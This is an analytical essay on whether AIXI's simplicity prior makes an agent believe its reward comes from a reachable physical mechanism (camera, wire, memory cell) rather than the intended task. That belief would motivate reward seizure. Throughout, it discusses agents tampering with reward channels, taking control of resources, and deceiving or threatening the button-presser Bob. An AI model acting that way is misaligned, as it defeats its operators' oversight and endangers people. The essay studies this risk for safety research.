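# Does the Solomonoff prior favour the hypothesis that reward comes from a physical mechanism the agent can reach?

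## The universal prior, AIXI and two explanations of the same rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, receives observations and a numerical reward, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime. Suppose an operator sits at a computer running such an agent and presses the 1 key when its work satisfies her and the 0 key when it does not. Each key press stores a value in a memory cell, and the agent receives that value as its reward. After a thousand rounds, the agent has a record of a thousand rewards. To choose its next actions well, it has to predict the rewards they will bring.

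At least two explanations fit the record. Under one, reward comes when the work satisfies the operator. Under the other, reward comes when the memory cell holds a 1, whatever put it there. So far both have predicted the same rewards, because only the operator has touched the keys and nothing else has altered the cell. Their predictions would differ if a cat walked across the keyboard, or if the agent found its own way to write to the cell. An agent that believes the first explanation has a reason to do good work, but one that believes the second has that reason only until it finds a more reliable way to put a 1 in the cell. It then has a reason for *reward seizure*, which means taking lasting control of the process that delivers reward, including the resources needed to protect it.

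The choice between such explanations can be stated precisely for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter (2000) proposed in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* as a formal solution to the problem of acting well in an unknown world. AIXI considers every explanation of its experience that a computer could run, and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Nobody can build AIXI, because no algorithm computes the quantities it needs, but it serves as a theoretical limit. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), puts "Universal AI", the theory built around AIXI, at the far end of the continuum of machine intelligence.

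In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) note that one of AIXI's hypotheses is "I receive reward according to which key is pressed on a certain computer". They expect this hypothesis to come to dominate AIXI's beliefs because it is true. If some course of action would then let AIXI take over the world and set its own reward to the maximum, they predict that AIXI would find it and carry it out. Whether being true is enough for the hypothesis to dominate depends in part on how much weight it starts with.

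Teaching by reward creates this ambiguity. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compare it to testing an animal. The tester cannot explain the goal, so she gives the animal food for the right behaviour, and it becomes hard to tell whether the animal is failing at the task or has not yet learned what the task is. An agent in the operator's chair-side computer must likewise infer from its rewards what they depend on.

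### Programs as hypotheses

At each step $t$, the agent outputs an action $a_t$, and the environment then returns a *percept* $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, which consists of an observation and a reward. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the environment as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine reads the agent's actions from one tape, writes percepts on another, and computes on a third that the agent cannot read. A hypothesis about the world is therefore a program $q$ that turns any sequence of actions into a sequence of percepts.

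Comparing programs by length requires a fixed programming language. Formally this is a universal Turing machine $U$, the *reference machine*, whose choice shifts all the lengths to some degree. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The conditional version, $K(x \mid y)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when given $y$ as input, so the program can leave out any information about $x$ that $y$ already supplies. No algorithm computes $K$, but an algorithm can approach it from above by finding ever shorter programs.

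Complexity becomes probability by way of a thought experiment. Feed the reference machine random bits, one coin toss at a time. A particular program of length $\ell$ turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and the chance that the machine prints something beginning with $x$ is the sum over all programs that do so:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)} \;\ge\; 2^{-K(x)}$$

This is the *Solomonoff prior*, or universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. Each extra bit halves a program's share, so the shortest programs dominate the sum. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) interprets the prior as a compromise between Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the facts and Ockham's advice to keep only the simplest, since it includes all of them but gives simpler ones more weight.

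For an agent, the programs must also read actions, and the prior probability of a run of percepts, given the actions, is

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:t})=e_{1:t}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Hutter weights each program by its length. Weighting by complexity gives nearly the same result, because every program has an equivalent whose length roughly equals its complexity. A hypothesis $\nu$ therefore starts with a weight $w(\nu)$ of about $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

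Experience then changes the weights by Bayes' rule. Write $h$ for the history so far and $\nu(h)$ for the probability that hypothesis $\nu$ gave to the percepts in it, given the actions the agent took:

$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(h)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,\nu'(h)}$$

For programs that make definite predictions this is a simple affair. A program that gets one percept wrong drops out, and the survivors keep their relative standing. For two hypotheses at a time, the rule reads more plainly as odds:

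$$\frac{w(\nu_1 \mid h)}{w(\nu_2 \mid h)} = \frac{w(\nu_1)}{w(\nu_2)} \cdot \frac{\nu_1(h)}{\nu_2(h)}$$

If both hypotheses gave the same probability to everything that has happened, the last factor is 1, and the odds after a thousand steps are the same as at the start. The two explanations of the operator's rewards meet this condition, so any preference the agent has between them comes from the prior.

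### AIXI's choice rule

With the weights in place, Hutter's agent acts as follows at step $k$:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\; \max_{p} \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{<k})=e_{<k}} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, V^{pq}_{km}$$

Here $p$ is a policy, a complete rule for responding to whatever happens. The maximum is over the policies that match the agent's past actions and take $a_k$ next. $V^{pq}_{km}$ is the total reward $r_k + \dots + r_m$ that policy $p$ would collect in world $q$ from now until the agent's life ends at step $m$.

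AIXI evaluates each policy by running it in every program that reproduces the past exactly. It multiplies the total reward the policy earns in each program by that program's weight, then sums the results. It takes the first action of the policy with the highest sum, receives a new percept, and repeats the process. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) equivalently describes AIXI as the optimal policy in the "mixture environment", the weighted blend of all the candidate worlds.

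AIXI never settles on one hypothesis. A program with little weight stays in the sum for as long as it fits the past, and it can still change a decision if enough reward depends on it. This is a design choice, and Cohen and his co-authors describe an alternative agent, BoMAI, that plans with the single most probable world-model. For an agent of that kind, a slight edge in weight can determine which model it plans with.

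The only trace of the designers' purpose in the rule is the number $r$ inside each percept.

### What a program's reward is about

Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that predicts the whole stream of percepts, meaning observations and rewards together. It is not a sentence such as "reward is about the operator" or "reward is about the memory cell", and the program need not include any label for what the reward stands for. Cohen and colleagues treat such world-models as black boxes because a model may predict perfectly and still contain nothing that a person would recognise as a picture of the world.

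They do, however, give a test for what a black box models. The test concerns a feature $F$ of the real world with a value between 0 and 1, such as the operator's satisfaction. A program *models* $F$ with its reward output if, for every possible sequence of actions and at every step, its rewards have the same probability distribution as $F$ would have in reality had the agent taken those actions. They concede that defining "feature of the real world" rigorously in mathematics would be an enormous project, and claim only that someone could do it in principle.

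This definition covers "every possible sequence of actions", including those the agent never takes. A prediction is called *on-policy* when it concerns only the actions the agent actually takes. On-policy, the operator's satisfaction and the memory cell have matched at every step, so a program that models one has been as accurate as a program that models the other. Cohen and his co-authors describe a similar case, in which one model outputs the reward that the operator gives and another outputs the reward that the computer has stored. These models can both be accurate on-policy as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. Their predictions differ for actions nobody has tried, which Hutter's convergence theorem does not cover, and AIXI uses those predictions whenever it evaluates a new plan.

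A *task hypothesis* is a program in which reward depends on the outcome the designers meant to reward, here the operator's satisfaction. A *mechanism hypothesis* is a program in which reward depends on the state of the device that delivers it, such as a camera, a wire or a memory cell. Both terms describe from the outside what a program computes, and neither appears in AIXI's formula. Many programs that fit the past belong to neither class, because their rewards depend on things we have no word for.

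Michael Cohen calls the two explanations the *distal* and the *proximal* model. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, he explains them with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between zero and one. A camera films the box, a character-recognition program reads the image, and the agent receives the result as reward. The distal model equates reward with the number on the box, and the proximal model equates it with the number the camera records. If someone puts a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera, the two models predict different rewards. Cohen adds that there is a whole class of proximal models, since reward could equally be the number that travels down a wire after the character recognition. In the operator's case, too, the mechanism might be the key, the cable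 or the memory cell, and each version is a separate program with its own weight.

By assumption, the box measures the right thing, so a task hypothesis about the box leads to good behaviour, and any trouble must come from the link between box and agent. With a human operator, the designers would also have to decide whether her satisfaction is worth maximising. Using a box avoids that question, which doesn't affect which of the two programs is shorter.

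### Counting the bits

Comparing the lengths of the two hypotheses requires a way to divide a program into parts. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, provides a precedent from the philosophy of physics. He argues that a theory of the whole universe predicts nothing until one adds where in that universe the observer is. Sometimes this addition is short. In a model with the Sun at the centre and eight planets around it, naming the observer's planet takes three bits. At other times the addition is so long that it cancels the advantage of a short theory. Writing the whole numbers in binary, one after another, produces a string that contains every finite string, including a complete description of our universe. A tiny program can print it, but predicting anything from it requires knowing where in the string to look, and specifying the place takes as many bits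 as specifying the universe itself. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) sums up Hutter's proposal as minimising the length of the theory plus the length of the part that locates the observer.

If the agent receives rewards, the program also needs a part that outputs them. Let $W$ be the *world model*, the part of the program that computes how the world changes in response to actions. Let $O$ and $R$ be *readout rules*, which specify the features of the modelled world that the program outputs as observation and reward, respectively. In the operator's case, $O$ might pick out the text that reaches the agent's input, and $R$ might pick out either the operator's satisfaction or the contents of the memory cell.

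The chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity gives the cost of the whole. For any two objects, the complexity of the pair is the complexity of the first plus the complexity of the second given the first:

$$K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y \mid x^*) + O(1)$$

Here $x^*$ is the shortest program for $x$, and $O(1)$ is an error that stays below some fixed constant however complex $x$ and $y$ become. Ordinary information theory has a rule of the same shape that holds for averages over random outcomes, and *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls it "truly remarkable" that this one holds for individual objects. Apply it once to split off the reward readout from everything else, and again to split the observation readout from the world model:

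$$K(W, O, R) \approx K(W) + K(O \mid W) + K(R \mid W, O)$$

(The stars are left out for legibility. They matter for small differences: conditioning on $x$ itself in place of $x^*$ makes the error grow with the logarithm of the complexities, and for a program of ten thousand bits that logarithm is already about 13.)

The length of the program is roughly the length of the world model, plus the length of the observation readout given that model, plus the length of the reward readout given both. "Given" means that a readout's length excludes anything already described. If the world model describes computers and people in detail, for example, the reward readout can refer to them without explaining what they are.

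Now suppose a task hypothesis and a mechanism hypothesis share the same $W$ and the same $O$. Their weights are about 2 to the minus their total lengths, the shared terms cancel, and what remains is

$$\log_2 \frac{w(\text{task})}{w(\text{mechanism})} \approx K(R_{\text{mech}} \mid W, O) - K(R_{\text{task}} \mid W, O)$$

The prior odds depend only on the two reward readouts. Any random detail that both programs must reproduce, such as noise in the camera image, also cancels out.

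Suppose the world model takes 10,000 bits, the observation readout takes 300, and the reward readouts of two hypotheses, A and B, differ by 10 bits. These figures only illustrate the proportions, since nobody has measured any of these quantities. In the table, either A or B could be the task hypothesis.

| Part of the program (illustrative bits) | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 10,000 | 10,000 |
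| Observation readout, given the world model | 300 | 300 |
| Reward readout, given both | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 10,340 | 10,350 |

The programs differ in length by about a tenth of one per cent. Their weights are $2^{-10{,}340}$ and $2^{-10{,}350}$, a ratio of $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1. An agent that had only these two hypotheses left would assign A a probability of 99.9 per cent. A one-bit difference would mean odds of 2 to 1, and a 20-bit difference about a million to one. In the interview, Cohen mentions an extreme case in which one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than another. That ratio requires a difference of 30 bits, which is less than four characters of ordinary text at eight bits each.

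This sensitivity makes the accounting powerful but fragile. The $O(1)$ terms do not grow with the size of the world model, but they could still come to ten bits or more. The division into three parts is also an assumption. One can always combine $W$, $O$ and $R$ into a working program by adding a small fixed number of bits, so their total length plus those bits is an upper limit on the length of the shortest program for a hypothesis. It is not a lower limit, because a shorter program might produce the same percepts without a separate world model. If only one of the two hypotheses had such a program, the odds would shift in its favour.

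The dispute is over which hypothesis has the shorter reward readout, and whether the two share everything else. One side holds that the mechanism hypothesis adds little length. Cohen argues that an agent whose work demands a detailed understanding of cameras and computers already needs most of what that hypothesis requires. Another side holds that the intended task is the shorter explanation, at least in some settings. Cohen agrees in the case of an agent that plays chess, where he finds "I get reward when I win" far simpler than a story about planet Earth and a computer that simulates a chess game. A third view is that the prior alone doesn't settle the question, because the lengths depend on the choice of reference machine. How much the prediction of reward seizure depends on the answer is a further question, since AIXI keeps the less favoured hypothesis in its sum and may be able to test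 it.

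## The case that the reachable mechanism gets high weight

In Cohen's magic box example, the number on the box is by stipulation never wrong, so the designers have rewarded the right thing. But the camera that reads the box still gives the agent a second explanation of its rewards. For this reason, Cohen is not fond of the phrase "specification gaming". He argues in the Hear This Idea interview that it suggests a more careful designer could have avoided the problem.

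Cohen says that sending economic data from a Bloomberg terminal over the internet would not avoid the problem, because some physical system must still carry the number to the agent. He also considers replacing the number with a typed instruction, "make the world better". He doesn't think this is impossible, but nobody has shown convincingly where such a sentence would go in a program that selects actions. As long as an agent learns about its goal from what it receives, some device must deliver that information, and the agent can form a mechanism hypothesis about that device.

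Arbital's *Environmental goals* shows in a toy problem why the record cannot choose between such hypotheses. An observer presses a button whenever there is an apricot on a plate, and the agent receives the press as reward. Let $E_1$ stand for the apricot, and let $E_2, \dots, E_n$ stand for everything else about the environment. During training the agent's actions are too limited to affect some of these variables, $E_{m+1}$ to $E_n$, which stay at zero. While they do,

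$$R_t = E_{1,t}$$

and reward tracks the apricot perfectly. At other values of those variables, the agent can get reward without an apricot, for instance by controlling the button or by changing the link between the button and its own input. Any program that outputs $E_1$ while the variables are zero fits the training record, whatever it outputs elsewhere.

### Shared cost

The main reason to expect the mechanism hypothesis to be short is that the agent's world model already contains most of it. Cohen's version of this argument concerns agents whose tasks require them to understand computers, cameras and the rest of the world's infrastructure. Such an agent must model all this in detail anyway, so adding "reward is the number the camera records" does not add much to the model's length.

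Any short program for the whole record will include a detailed model of cameras, whether its rewards depend on the task or on the mechanism. The model adds thousands of bits to the program, but over a long record it saves more by predicting the observations better. Hutter handles theories that predict only part of what an observer sees by adding a table of the bits they miss, and he counts the table towards the length of the theory. Suppose that a detailed world model takes 10,000 bits more than a crude one but predicts each camera image better, saving 50 bits of table per image. (All the bit counts for readouts and world models in this section are illustrative.) With their tables included, the two theories are equally long after 200 images, and after 2,000 images the detailed one is 90,000 bits shorter.

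A bottom-up model of the universe may also be shorter than expected. Hutter estimates that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would take around ten pages, or 20,000 characters, and conjectures that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. Chemistry, cameras and people follow from the physics, so the program doesn't have to describe them separately. Encoding which random quantum events actually happened adds an enormous number of bits, but the task and mechanism hypotheses both need those bits, so they cancel when the two are compared.

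So the two hypotheses share the world model $W$ and the observation readout $O$, and differ in the reward readout $R$. Suppose the mechanism readout takes 20 bits and the task readout 200. Then

$$\log_2 \frac{w(\text{mechanism})}{w(\text{task})} \approx 200 - 20 = 180$$

and the odds in favour of the mechanism are $2^{180}$ to 1, or about $1.5 \times 10^{54}$ to 1. AIXI would begin almost certain of the mechanism, and no record that fits both hypotheses equally would change its mind.

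The 20-bit figure is plausible if the world model already has something like an inventory of the machine's parts, because 20 bits are enough to pick one item from a list of about a million. The 200 bits for the task are equivalent to twenty-five characters of text, which would be little for defining an operator's satisfaction from scratch, but the task readout can also use the world model. A model that predicts what the operator types must already represent a good deal about her, possibly including her satisfaction. Sharing the world model therefore shortens both readouts. It supports the 20-bit figure, but the 200-bit figure depends on whether human intention is short to describe, which is a separate dispute.

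The argument can do without the 200, however. No readout has a negative length, so the task hypothesis can never be shorter than the mechanism hypothesis by more than the length of the mechanism readout:

$$\log_2 \frac{w(\text{task})}{w(\text{mechanism})} \le K(R_{\text{mech}} \mid W, O) + O(1)$$

If the mechanism readout takes 20 bits to describe, the task hypothesis can be at most about a million times more likely than the mechanism hypothesis, up to a constant factor. This limit holds even if the task takes no bits to describe. It requires only that the two hypotheses share $W$ and $O$, and it fails when the task hypothesis doesn't need the world model, as in Cohen's chess example.

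### Adjacency

The second argument starts from the observation readout $O$, which ties the world model to one particular agent. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, an essay on how an agent could reason about physics from inside the universe, calls such ties "bridge rules". They translate the state of matter into, for example, the pixel values of the agent's camera, and they make a hypothesis considerably longer.

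Estimates of their length differ widely. Hutter allows about 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 bits for the planet and 33 bits for one person among seven billion, for a total of 111. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, Paul Christiano imagines an AIXI-like agent in an indestructible box, with one wire going in and another coming out. He assumes that it would take 10,000 bits to specify the signals on these wires, even given a full description of the universe. Part of the gap arises because Hutter's total covers only locating a person, while Christiano's must also cover how the physical state of a wire becomes a string of bits.

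The comparison between the task and mechanism hypotheses hardly depends on who is closer to the truth. To output the observations, every physical hypothesis has to locate the agent's computer and the place where input enters it, then decode the physical state there into bits. The reward arrives at the same place, a moment later or a few memory cells along. A mechanism hypothesis that has located the observations can therefore specify the reward by adding something like "and the next eight bits are the reward".

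In the formal set-up that Cohen and colleagues use for BoMAI, the program doesn't need even this addition. A hypothesis outputs one string of bits at each step, and a decoding function splits the string into an observation and a reward. The function is fixed in advance and is the same for every hypothesis, so it adds nothing to any program's length. In the best case for the mechanism, the signal on the agent's input wire is already in the format that the function decodes, so a program that copies whatever arrives on the wire will output the right rewards without any reward readout. A task hypothesis has to copy the observation, stop copying, compute something else about the world, and output the result where the reward bits belong. If the format differs, the mechanism program must include a conversion, though any program that copies observations from the same wire needs much of that conversion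 anyway.

Adjacency thus reduces the mechanism readout from 20 bits to perhaps a few, which also reduces the largest lead the task hypothesis could have. The unknown constants in the bit count may then be larger than the readout.

Christiano drew a different conclusion from his wires. He argued that the laws of physics already determine what the agent's computer will output, so the shortest model would ignore the agent's choices. An agent that believed this model would think its actions had no effect and would behave erratically. *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* (2025) replies that Hutter's formalism gives every hypothesis the agent's actions as input, so a program need not explain where they come from. This reply addresses only the output wire. Hypotheses must still produce the agent's percepts, so they still need bits to locate the input wire, and the adjacency argument that depends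 on those bits is unaffected.

A more serious limit of the argument is that the mechanism is not the only thing nearby. In the magic box example, a program that has found the camera can describe the box as "the object the camera is pointing at". Reading the number from the box instead of from the camera's image may take only another dozen bits. The operator is also easy to find, since she is sitting at the keyboard, and a program that has located the computer does not need Hutter's 111 bits again to locate her. It still has to specify which of her many states counts as satisfaction. Adjacency means that the last link in the delivery chain takes very few bits to specify, but it doesn't mean that the task takes many. For the magic box, it suggests a modest lead for the mechanism, far less than 180 bits.

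### Many variants of the mechanism

The mechanism hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, one for each link between the camera and the memory cell. Arbital's apricot example has a similar chain, from the observer to the button, then to the agent's percept, and then to the sensory channel itself. There seem to be many ways for reward to depend on a mechanism and only one way for it to depend on the task. One might therefore expect the mechanism hypothesis to gain weight, because each variant would add its own to the total.

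It doesn't, because a program must specify which variant it means. Suppose that "reward is the value at some link in the delivery chain" takes $c$ bits and that there are $n$ equally simple links. Choosing one of them takes a further $\log_2 n$ bits, so each variant has a weight of $2^{-(c + \log_2 n)}$, and the total is

$$n \cdot 2^{-(c + \log_2 n)} = n \cdot \frac{2^{-c}}{n} = 2^{-c}$$

which is the weight of the undivided class. If $c$ is 20, the figures are as follows.

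| Number of equally simple variants | Bits for each variant | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-20}$ |
| 8 | 23 | $2^{-23}$ | $2^{-20}$ |
| 1,048,576 | 40 | $2^{-40}$ | $2^{-20}$ |

The last row might describe a cable where the relevant voltage could be at any of about a million points. Dividing the cable more finely produces more hypotheses, but each gets proportionally less weight.

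Someone might object that "camera", "wire" and so on could each have a 20-bit readout of its own, so that eight of them would add up to $2^{-17}$. That is possible, but it would mean that the class as a whole takes about 17 bits to describe and was cheaper than it looked. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) proves the general result. If $f$ is a simple rule that assigns each variant $x$ to a class $y$, then

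$$\sum_{x\,:\,f(x)=y} 2^{-K(x)} = 2^{-K(y)}$$

up to a constant factor. Rathmanner and Hutter call this property *regrouping invariance* and note that a prior rarely has it. The usual alternative, which gives every option an equal share, does not. Someone who divides belief equally among "task", "camera", "wire" and "memory cell" gives the mechanism three quarters of the total simply by having listed three kinds of it. The 2007 paper's own example concerns ravens. If one treats every possible proportion of black to non-black ravens as equally likely, the expected proportion of black ones is a half. Splitting "non-black" into "white" and "coloured" and treating all three-way proportions as equally likely reduces it to a third, although nobody has looked at a raven.

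The theorem requires a simple sorting rule, and it isn't obvious that a short rule could sort programs into those about the task and those about the mechanism, because working out what a black-box program models may be very hard. The calculation in the table doesn't need such a rule, only a program that describes the delivery chain and then names one link in it.

Having many versions therefore doesn't by itself change the mechanism's total weight in AIXI's beliefs. The same holds for the task, which also comes in versions, such as the operator's satisfaction at the time, her satisfaction after checking the work, or the quality of the work itself. But the number of versions can matter for an agent that plans with its single most probable model, as BoMAI does. Suppose the mechanism class takes 20 bits and divides into eight versions of 23 bits each, while a single task hypothesis takes 21 bits.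 AIXI would favour the mechanism class by 2 to 1, but the agent with a single model would plan with the task hypothesis because it takes fewer bits than any one version of the mechanism.

### Truth and simplicity

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter expect AIXI to give most of its weight to the hypothesis that reward follows the key pressed, because that hypothesis is true. Their reason does not depend on program length.

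A true hypothesis gains on its rivals through evidence, because it doesn't need added errors to fit the data and they lose weight whenever they predict worse. Suppose the operator is satisfied but presses the 0 key by accident, and then types an apology. Under the key hypothesis, one slip explains both the reward of 0 and the apology. Under the satisfaction hypothesis, the slip explains only the apology. The reward should still have been 1, so the program also needs an unrelated error in the reward. If it assigns such errors a probability of one in a thousand, the incident reduces its weight by about 10 bits, enough to cancel a 10-bit advantage in length.

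Given enough evidence of this kind, a true hypothesis can overcome any finite disadvantage in prior weight. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* shows that if $\mu$ is the true environment, the expected error of the universal prior's predictions, summed over all time, is at most $K(\mu) \ln 2$. A more complex truth takes longer to learn, in proportion to its complexity, but the predictions eventually become accurate as long as the true hypothesis starts with some weight. The bound doesn't help to rule out a false rival that has matched the truth at every step so far. Even if the key hypothesis is true, it therefore gains no advantage over the satisfaction hypothesis until something happens on which their predictions differ.

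It is also debatable which hypothesis is true. In the interview, a host asks Cohen whether the reward comes from the box or the camera. He answers that one should call both models equally correct as long as the agent never interrupts the channel between them. An interruption there would count against the box, and one between key and agent would likewise count against the key hypothesis. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) point out in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, an earlier paper on BoMAI, that the rewards end up "set in silicon", and that an advanced agent might wonder whether someone could tamper with the memory cell. If someone did, the agent would receive the altered value whichever key the operator had pressed, so "reward follows the key" is strictly speaking false, and "reward is what the computer has stored" is closer to the truth.

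The prediction that the agent will seize its reward may not depend on which of these gets the most weight, since the agent could reach both the key and the memory cell. *Save the princess: a tale of AIXI and utility*, an essay on giving AIXI goals of its own, considers an agent that receives reward whenever a man named Bob pushes a button. The agent could deceive or threaten Bob, or have someone more compliant replace him. Rewarding the agent in this way "only ensures that the button gets pressed". This claim is about how the set-up really works, and it would be just as true if the button hypothesis were a thousand bits longer than the hypothesis that reward follows Bob's wishes.

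The arguments from simplicity, which are shared description length and adjacency, support the mechanism hypothesis before any evidence arrives that could distinguish the hypotheses. The argument from truth applies once such evidence arrives, even if the mechanism hypothesis started with much less weight than its rivals.

### What Cohen's argument requires

The 20-bit and 200-bit readouts overwhelmingly favour the mechanism, but Cohen assumes only that the two models will probably be about equally plausible, or at least that the agent will not consider the distal model "way more plausible" from the start. He adds that this depends on the agent, its environment and how it receives reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of his work with Hutter and Michael Osborne, says only that an advanced agent should take seriously the possibility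 that reward comes when its sensors enter certain states, such as a camera detecting a smile.

Cohen's claim can therefore be true when "the mechanism is simpler" is false. The table shows how far apart the two claims are.

| Mechanism readout minus task readout (illustrative bits) | Odds of task to mechanism | Is the mechanism simpler? | Is Cohen's assumption true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −180 | 1 to $2^{180}$ | Yes | Yes |
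| 0 | 1 to 1 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | No | Arguable |
| 30 | About a billion to 1 | No | Doubtful |
| 180 | $2^{180}$ to 1 | No | No |

The middle rows are uncertain because "way more plausible" has no fixed value in bits. Cohen cares about whether the agent would try to find out which model is right. He says that an agent should not try to test two hypotheses if it thinks one is a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. An agent with a long future has more to gain from a test, so it may take a less likely hypothesis seriously.

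In the Oxford summary, Cohen also argues, without mentioning program length, that if people can work out some possible ways an agent's actions lead to reward, a very advanced agent can be expected to notice them too. Noticing the mechanism hypothesis is no obstacle for AIXI, so the open question is whether the hypothesis has enough weight. People can state it in a sentence, which is some evidence that it has a short description, at least in a language that already has words for cameras and computers.

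Shared description length and adjacency support Cohen's assumption better than they support the claim that the mechanism is simpler. Showing that the mechanism is simpler requires knowing the length of the task readout, but a short mechanism readout is enough to show that the task isn't overwhelmingly favoured, because its length limits the task's lead. Even if human satisfaction takes only five bits to describe, a 20-bit mechanism readout is just 15 bits longer, which gives odds of about 33,000 to 1 in favour of the task. To get odds of $2^{180}$, a critic would have to show either that the mechanism readout is much longer than it looks or that the task hypothesis can predict the agent's whole experience without the long world model.

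## The case that the intended task is the shorter explanation

If the task and mechanism hypotheses share a world model, the task hypothesis can be shorter by at most the length of the mechanism readout. In chess, they don't have to share one. Cohen concedes in the Hear This Idea interview that "I get reward when I win" is far simpler in that setting than a physical account in which a computer on Earth simulates the game. The simpler hypothesis only needs to describe the board, the rules and the result.

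Suppose the game takes 2,000 bits. The physical account takes 10,320, made up of 10,000 for the world model, 300 for the observation readout and 20 for the reward readout. (All the bit counts in this section are illustrative, except the sizes of real chess programs.) Then

$$\log_2 \frac{w(\text{task})}{w(\text{mechanism})} \approx 10{,}320 - 2{,}000 = 8{,}320$$

and the odds in favour of the task are $2^{8{,}320}$ to 1, a number with more than 2,500 digits. Cohen concludes that an agent that plans rationally would take the task model for granted and spend no time testing it.

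The figure for the game is about the right size. *Toledo Atomchess Game*, a programmer's page about a very small chess program, gives its length as 326 bytes (2,608 bits) of x86 machine code. The program also chooses moves, so a hypothesis could use it both to represent the game and as the opponent. The first version was 481 bytes long and took two days to write and debug, so the shortest possible program may well be smaller still. But some programs of this size leave out rules such as castling, and a simpler reference machine than an x86 processor would need extra code.

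The figure for the physical account is more likely to be too low. The bits that record which random quantum events happened cancel out when we compare two physical hypotheses, but not here, because the chess hypothesis doesn't need them. A physical program must produce a universe that contains this planet and this computer. This makes the program longer, whether it records the chance events that led there or generates many possible histories and gives a longer address for the computer among them.

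Cohen points out that programmers can give a real chess agent the code for the effects of its moves, which nobody can do for the real world. An agent with that code doesn't need to compare the lengths of the two explanations. AIXI does, because it gets no such code and has to infer the game from its percepts.

### When a program can leave out the world

The advantage doesn't depend on chess in particular. It requires only that a program can predict the percepts without modelling the world around the task. Let $G$ be the shortest program that models the task alone, and let $s$ be the average number of bits that a physical account saves on each observation by predicting it better. After $n$ observations, the lead of the task-only program over a physical mechanism hypothesis is

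$$L_n \approx K(W) + K(O \mid W) + K(R_{\text{mech}} \mid W, O) - K(G) - ns$$

If the physical account never predicts anything better, $s$ is zero and the lead never shrinks. Otherwise the lead shrinks with every observation that reveals something about the world outside the game. For instance, an agent that plays against people could predict their moves a little better if it knew which openings are in fashion or that players get tired in the evening.

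| What the chess agent observes | Saving from a physical account (illustrative) | When the lead of 8,320 bits is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Moves of a fixed chess program | 0 bits | Never |
| Moves of human opponents | 2 bits per game | After 4,160 games |
| Camera images of a real board | 50 bits per image | After 167 images |

A task hypothesis can still be viable without this lead, but only as a different program, such as "I get reward when I win the game on that board." This program can use the same detailed world model as the mechanism hypothesis, so its lead is again at most 20 bits, the length of the mechanism readout. Putting a camera over the board therefore reduces the largest possible lead from thousands of bits to 20.

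Chess is also unusual because its rules define what counts as winning, so the designers' goal and the program's scoring rule are the same, whereas in many games they differ. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent in the racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course, because a bug let it score highly by crashing round in circles. "Reward follows the score" needs no description of Earth, and it may well be shorter than "reward follows finishing the race". In a small, closed world, the intended task is a far shorter explanation than hypotheses about wires and memory cells on Earth, but not far shorter than a hypothesis about a faulty scoring rule inside the game.

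### Connecting the agent's actions to the physics

A chess program can respond to the agent's actions without extra machinery, since the rules of chess already take a move and return a new position. The laws of physics have no such slot for an agent's choice. If $P$ is a physical model that runs by itself, the program also needs an *input rule* $I$ that specifies where the chosen actions enter it:

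$$K(W) \approx K(P) + K(I \mid P)$$

Christiano's argument in *AIXI and Existential Despair* concerns the length of $I$. He compares two programs that each simulate the whole universe, including the agent's computer. One overrides the physics at the computer's output wire and sets the wire to whatever action the agent supplies. The other ignores the supplied action and lets the simulated computer produce the output. Since the simulated computer runs the same agent, the wire carries the same signal either way, and both programs reproduce the past perfectly. But the program that ignores the actions doesn't have to locate the output wire or specify how to set its voltage. Christiano estimates that this makes it around 10,000 bits shorter, and suspects the difference is larger.

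A mechanism hypothesis is useful for planning a seizure only if the agent's actions affect what happens in it, so it has to include the input rule $I$. If the 10,000 bits for the world model didn't already cover that rule, Christiano's figure for it would raise the chess hypothesis's lead from 8,320 bits to 18,320. The figure wouldn't change the comparison for the operator's agent at its keyboard. The task and mechanism hypotheses there are both physical and need the same input rule, so its length cancels.

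The rule could also be much shorter than 10,000 bits. In the discussion below the essay, a reader asks how many bits it takes to locate the output wire once the program has located the input wire. According to the reply, the number would be substantially lower, though still large enough for the argument. If the wires run side by side, it might be a few hundred bits or fewer.

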